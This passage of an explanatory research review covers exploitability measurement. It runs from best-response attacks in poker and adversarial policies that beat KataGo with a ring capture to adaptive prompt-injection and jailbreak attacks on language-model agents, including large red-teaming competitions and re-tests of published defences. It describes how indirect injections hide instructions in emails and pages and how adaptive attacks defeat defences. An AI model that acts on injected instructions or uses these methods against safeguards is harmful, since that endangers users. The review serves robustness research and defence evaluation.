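| Like the first, but folds in round 2 when it can only fold or call | 1 | 4.2 |
| Like the second, with a corresponding change to its folding | 3 | 5 |
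| 1,000 random strategies | 2.475 ± 0.016 | 2.536 ± 0.015 |

The large differences come from opponents that the researchers designed to make mistakes late in the game. Against random opponents, ABD won only about 2.5% more, which is probably a better estimate of its advantage against opponents not designed this way.

ABD also found the corner in a five-by-five game with two two-by-two ships and more than 10^50 possible courses of play. The opponent again had a single mistake, which the researchers had built in. The test shows that the method can run on a large game, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary program's exploitability the method would find.

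### Opponents that are unknown or change

In all these tests, the attacker knows the opponent's exact strategy, and the opponent never changes it. A developer who tests her own program can meet both conditions, but an outsider has to build a model of the opponent from observed play.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) studied this case in Leduc hold'em and two other small games. Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. Once it has strong evidence that the opponent deviates from equilibrium, it computes a form of restricted Nash response. It then calculates exactly how exploitable that response is and plays it only if the result is below a fixed limit, so a wrong model of the opponent can reduce the program's profit but can't push its exploitability past the limit.

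This protected the program from an opponent who pretended to be weak and then switched to a best response. It lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same program without the limit lost 1.25. But caution made it slow to act. Of twelve opponents who made small errors across many decisions, it acted against one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. In a slightly larger version of Leduc, three opponents had blunders worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to a best responder, but in situations so rare that the program won nothing from them in 800 hands. An attacker who knows the strategy can steer towards such a situation from the first hand. The exact safety check also works only in small games, since nobody can compute it for no-limit hold'em.

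CDBR and ABD need the rules of the game in a form that a program can search. Kubíček and Lisý (2025) remove this requirement in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*. Their system, LAMIR, learns a model of the game from records of complete games and groups similar situations to keep the search small. It aims for an equilibrium and doesn't learn how a particular opponent plays, so an attacker would still need the opponent's strategy. It isn't designed for games with chance events, such as the dealing of cards in poker.

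In small games, LAMIR with enough groups was less exploitable than RNaD, the self-play method used for comparison. In versions of Goofspiel too large to compute exact exploitability, Kubíček and Lisý had the two methods play each other, and LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of the time. Those wins give a lower bound on RNaD's exploitability but almost no information about LAMIR's.

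## Attackers that adapt to Go programs and language-model agents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained agents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These agents, called *adversarial policies*, make only legal moves and are trained solely to beat one fixed program, the *victim*. Wang and colleagues point out that the agents' results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The paper cites Lisý and Bowling for obtaining such bounds in poker, which is one documented link between Lisý's poker research and later work on AI robustness. Wang and colleagues could not use LBR because it relies on poker heuristics that do not carry over to Go.

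In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Both players see the whole board, but there are about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to compute an exact best response.

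### Learning to beat one program

Once a program's strategy is fixed, an attacker can treat the program as part of the environment and use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to look for the best reply. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method called approximate best response (ABR), which Milec and colleagues later compared with CDBR. The attacker searches ahead before each move, using its own neural network to propose its moves and the victim's network to predict the replies. The attacker's network then learns from the games' results.

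ABR needs no poker knowledge, but it doesn't always win more than LBR. In heads-up hold'em against a program that acts at random, ABR won 98.9% of what a best response would win, and LBR won 64.6%. Against a program that always calls, ABR won 69% and LBR won 99.1%. LBR did so well there because its assumptions describe that opponent exactly.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked their own copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. The attack worked in Go, but in chess ABR beat an early version of the program and none of the versions with at least twice as much training. Those versions were not strong, since even the full program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suspect the attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

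Timbers and colleagues also noticed that exploitability is a poor way to tell strong programs from weak ones in games like these. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best responder beats both every time. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it wins.

### The attack on KataGo

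Wang and colleagues used a similar method. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, though anyone with a copy of the program can. It started from a random network and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a superhuman player, so it first faced versions from partway through KataGo's training, then later ones, and finally versions that searched before moving.

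The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by leading it to pass when the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. Timbers and colleagues' attacker had found a similar trick. Human players would have removed the attacker's hopeless stones and awarded the game to KataGo, so one could dismiss these wins as a quirk of scoring. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

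They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before it moves. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players swap colours, this result means the repaired KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still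 won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo, even though it loses to amateurs.

Wang and colleagues consider that last fact essential. If the attacker had simply been better at Go, its wins would still have given a valid bound on exploitability, but they would not have revealed a specific blind spot.

People can carry out the attack by hand, so the weakness is more than theoretical, even though few opponents can train a neural network against their rival. One of the paper's co-authors, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs, including Leela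 Zero and ELF OpenGo. Without further training, the trained attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against those two, rates that badly understated a weakness a person could exploit consistently.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker's win rate fell to zero, measured over 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

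Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 network) | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 network) | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
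| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| New network architecture | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to withstand the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The final program rarely lost to any attacker it had already faced. But an attacker from outside the rounds, trained with less than 5% of the program's training compute, beat it with another variant of the ring attack. People can barely tell the variants apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence did not generalise from one variant to the next.

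The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top humans but had the same weakness. The researchers now suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only plays against an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does.

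Protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took little compute, and the nine rounds made new attacks harder when the program searched more. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits levelled off at 4% at 4,096 visits, after 1,401 days of processor time. A second fresh attacker also failed at high search. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so a tester with only the two fresh attackers might have wrongly concluded that search had nearly solved the problem.

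Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Neither team tested a Go program trained with the equilibrium-finding methods behind the strongest poker programs, and both suggest trying them. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been easy to defend, since the programs are far better than any human and an attacker can only place a stone or pass.

These 2024 results appear to be the latest published on attacking and defending KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, criticizes Wang and colleagues' attack and ABR for how much computation they require. It offers a less computationally demanding method that searches for situations a program handles badly, without training an attacker.

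### Adaptive attacks on language models

A language-model agent reads emails, web pages and files, some of which an attacker may have written. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in this material to make the agent do something its user does not want. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its developer's rules.

Developers have often tested defences only on a fixed list of old attacks, which is like testing a poker program only against last year's competitors. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against the specific defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to re-test 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two defences that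 rely on carefully worded instructions let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test set, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. In a separate contest, more than 500 people attacked some of the defences and succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results therefore don't show how much computing power was needed to break each defence, which Wang and Tseng measured in Go. They also followed each defence's original test procedure, so the attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

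*IterInject* (2026) shows how much adaptation can matter. An automated attacker tried 248 cases on each of four models and revised its attacks based on the responses. It succeeded in 635 of the 992 cases (64%), but in 616 of those only after revision. The starting attacks alone would have succeeded in about 2% of cases.

Some papers that introduce newer defences test them against adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% for six such attacks against its defence on two small models. But the same attacks had success rates of only 12.5% and 5% against MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, so they may be far from the strongest.

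*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, similar to the repeated rounds of attack and repair in Go. The success rates of three established adaptive attacks fell from 45–62% to 7–25%. The 25% was for the only one of the three that does not produce readable text, a type of attack that was not the defence's main focus.

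Another approach limits what an agent can do with untrusted text. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that optimises its attacks anew against each defence. The two defences that resisted these attacks best restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, such as the recipient of a message. Defences that try to recognise malicious text did worse, and training them on the new attacks would only produce another defence for the benchmark to optimise against.

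### A competition with 13 models

The largest public test is a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final answer did not reveal this to the user. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

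Attackers breached every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant, so more capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also stresses this point in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

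These rates are averages over attackers of very different skill, including all their experiments and dead ends. Suppose people try 1,000 attacks on an agent, and five work every time while the other 995 never work. The success rate is 0.5%, but anyone who knows one of the five can succeed at will. Something like this seems to have happened in the competition. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. The strongest known attack on Opus 4.5 therefore worked far more often than 0.5% of the time. Participants also found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios where they tried it (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

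Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but some may be more skilled than the average participant, so the rates are not an upper bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a single very strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded in 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower rate of 63% suggests that the model is much harder to attack in some scenarios than in others.

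### Results for newer models

Newer models do better on some of these tests. The Decoder reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, and that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 web-browsing scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, calls it the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Direct attacks by OpenAI's own automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time against one of these models.

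Such figures are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which used different tasks, reports a success rate against the model of 9.5% with one set of agent software and 12.5% with another. The rate against GPT-5.2 was about 65% with both.

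The choice of attacker also affects the results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and warns against using the results to compare models because Shade had trained against Claude models. Such comparisons can mislead, as in the Go experiments, where the attacker trained against KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero even though Leela Zero had the same weakness.

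Many failed attacks do not prove that a system is secure. After people had made 6,000 unsuccessful attempts on one AI assistant, the programmer Simon Willison still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. Willison (2026) agreed that newer models are much harder to attack, but said that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

### Where the comparison with games weakens

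Exploitability compares the best attacker's winnings with the value of the game, but neither is defined for a language-model agent. No scoring rule sets how much worse it is to leak a password than to delete a file. The attacker's gain also need not equal the user's loss, so the situation is not zero-sum and there may be no single value that good play guarantees.

If a perfect agent is assumed never to fall for an attack, the success rate of the best possible attack could play the role of exploitability, and the success rate of any actual attack would be a lower bound on it. But this measure does not account for usefulness, so a useless agent that ignored all its email would get a perfect score. Poker does not have this problem, because a program that folds every hand loses money.

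This kind of scoring can favor weak agents. In the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tests, the open model OSS-120B had an attack success rate of 30.9%, lower than the GPT models' rates, despite its weaker safety training. It could handle less text at once, so it missed some of the malicious instructions.

*INFUSE* (2026) tries to address the problem by scoring attacks and usefulness separately. Attackers took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, one of the lower rates, but it completed just 52.6% of tasks under attack, down from 75.0% without one. An attacker who wanted to steal data would usually have failed, while one who only wanted to disrupt the user's work would often have succeeded. To combine the two results into one score, someone would have to decide how many unfinished tasks are as bad as one hijacked agent, and the answer would differ between users.
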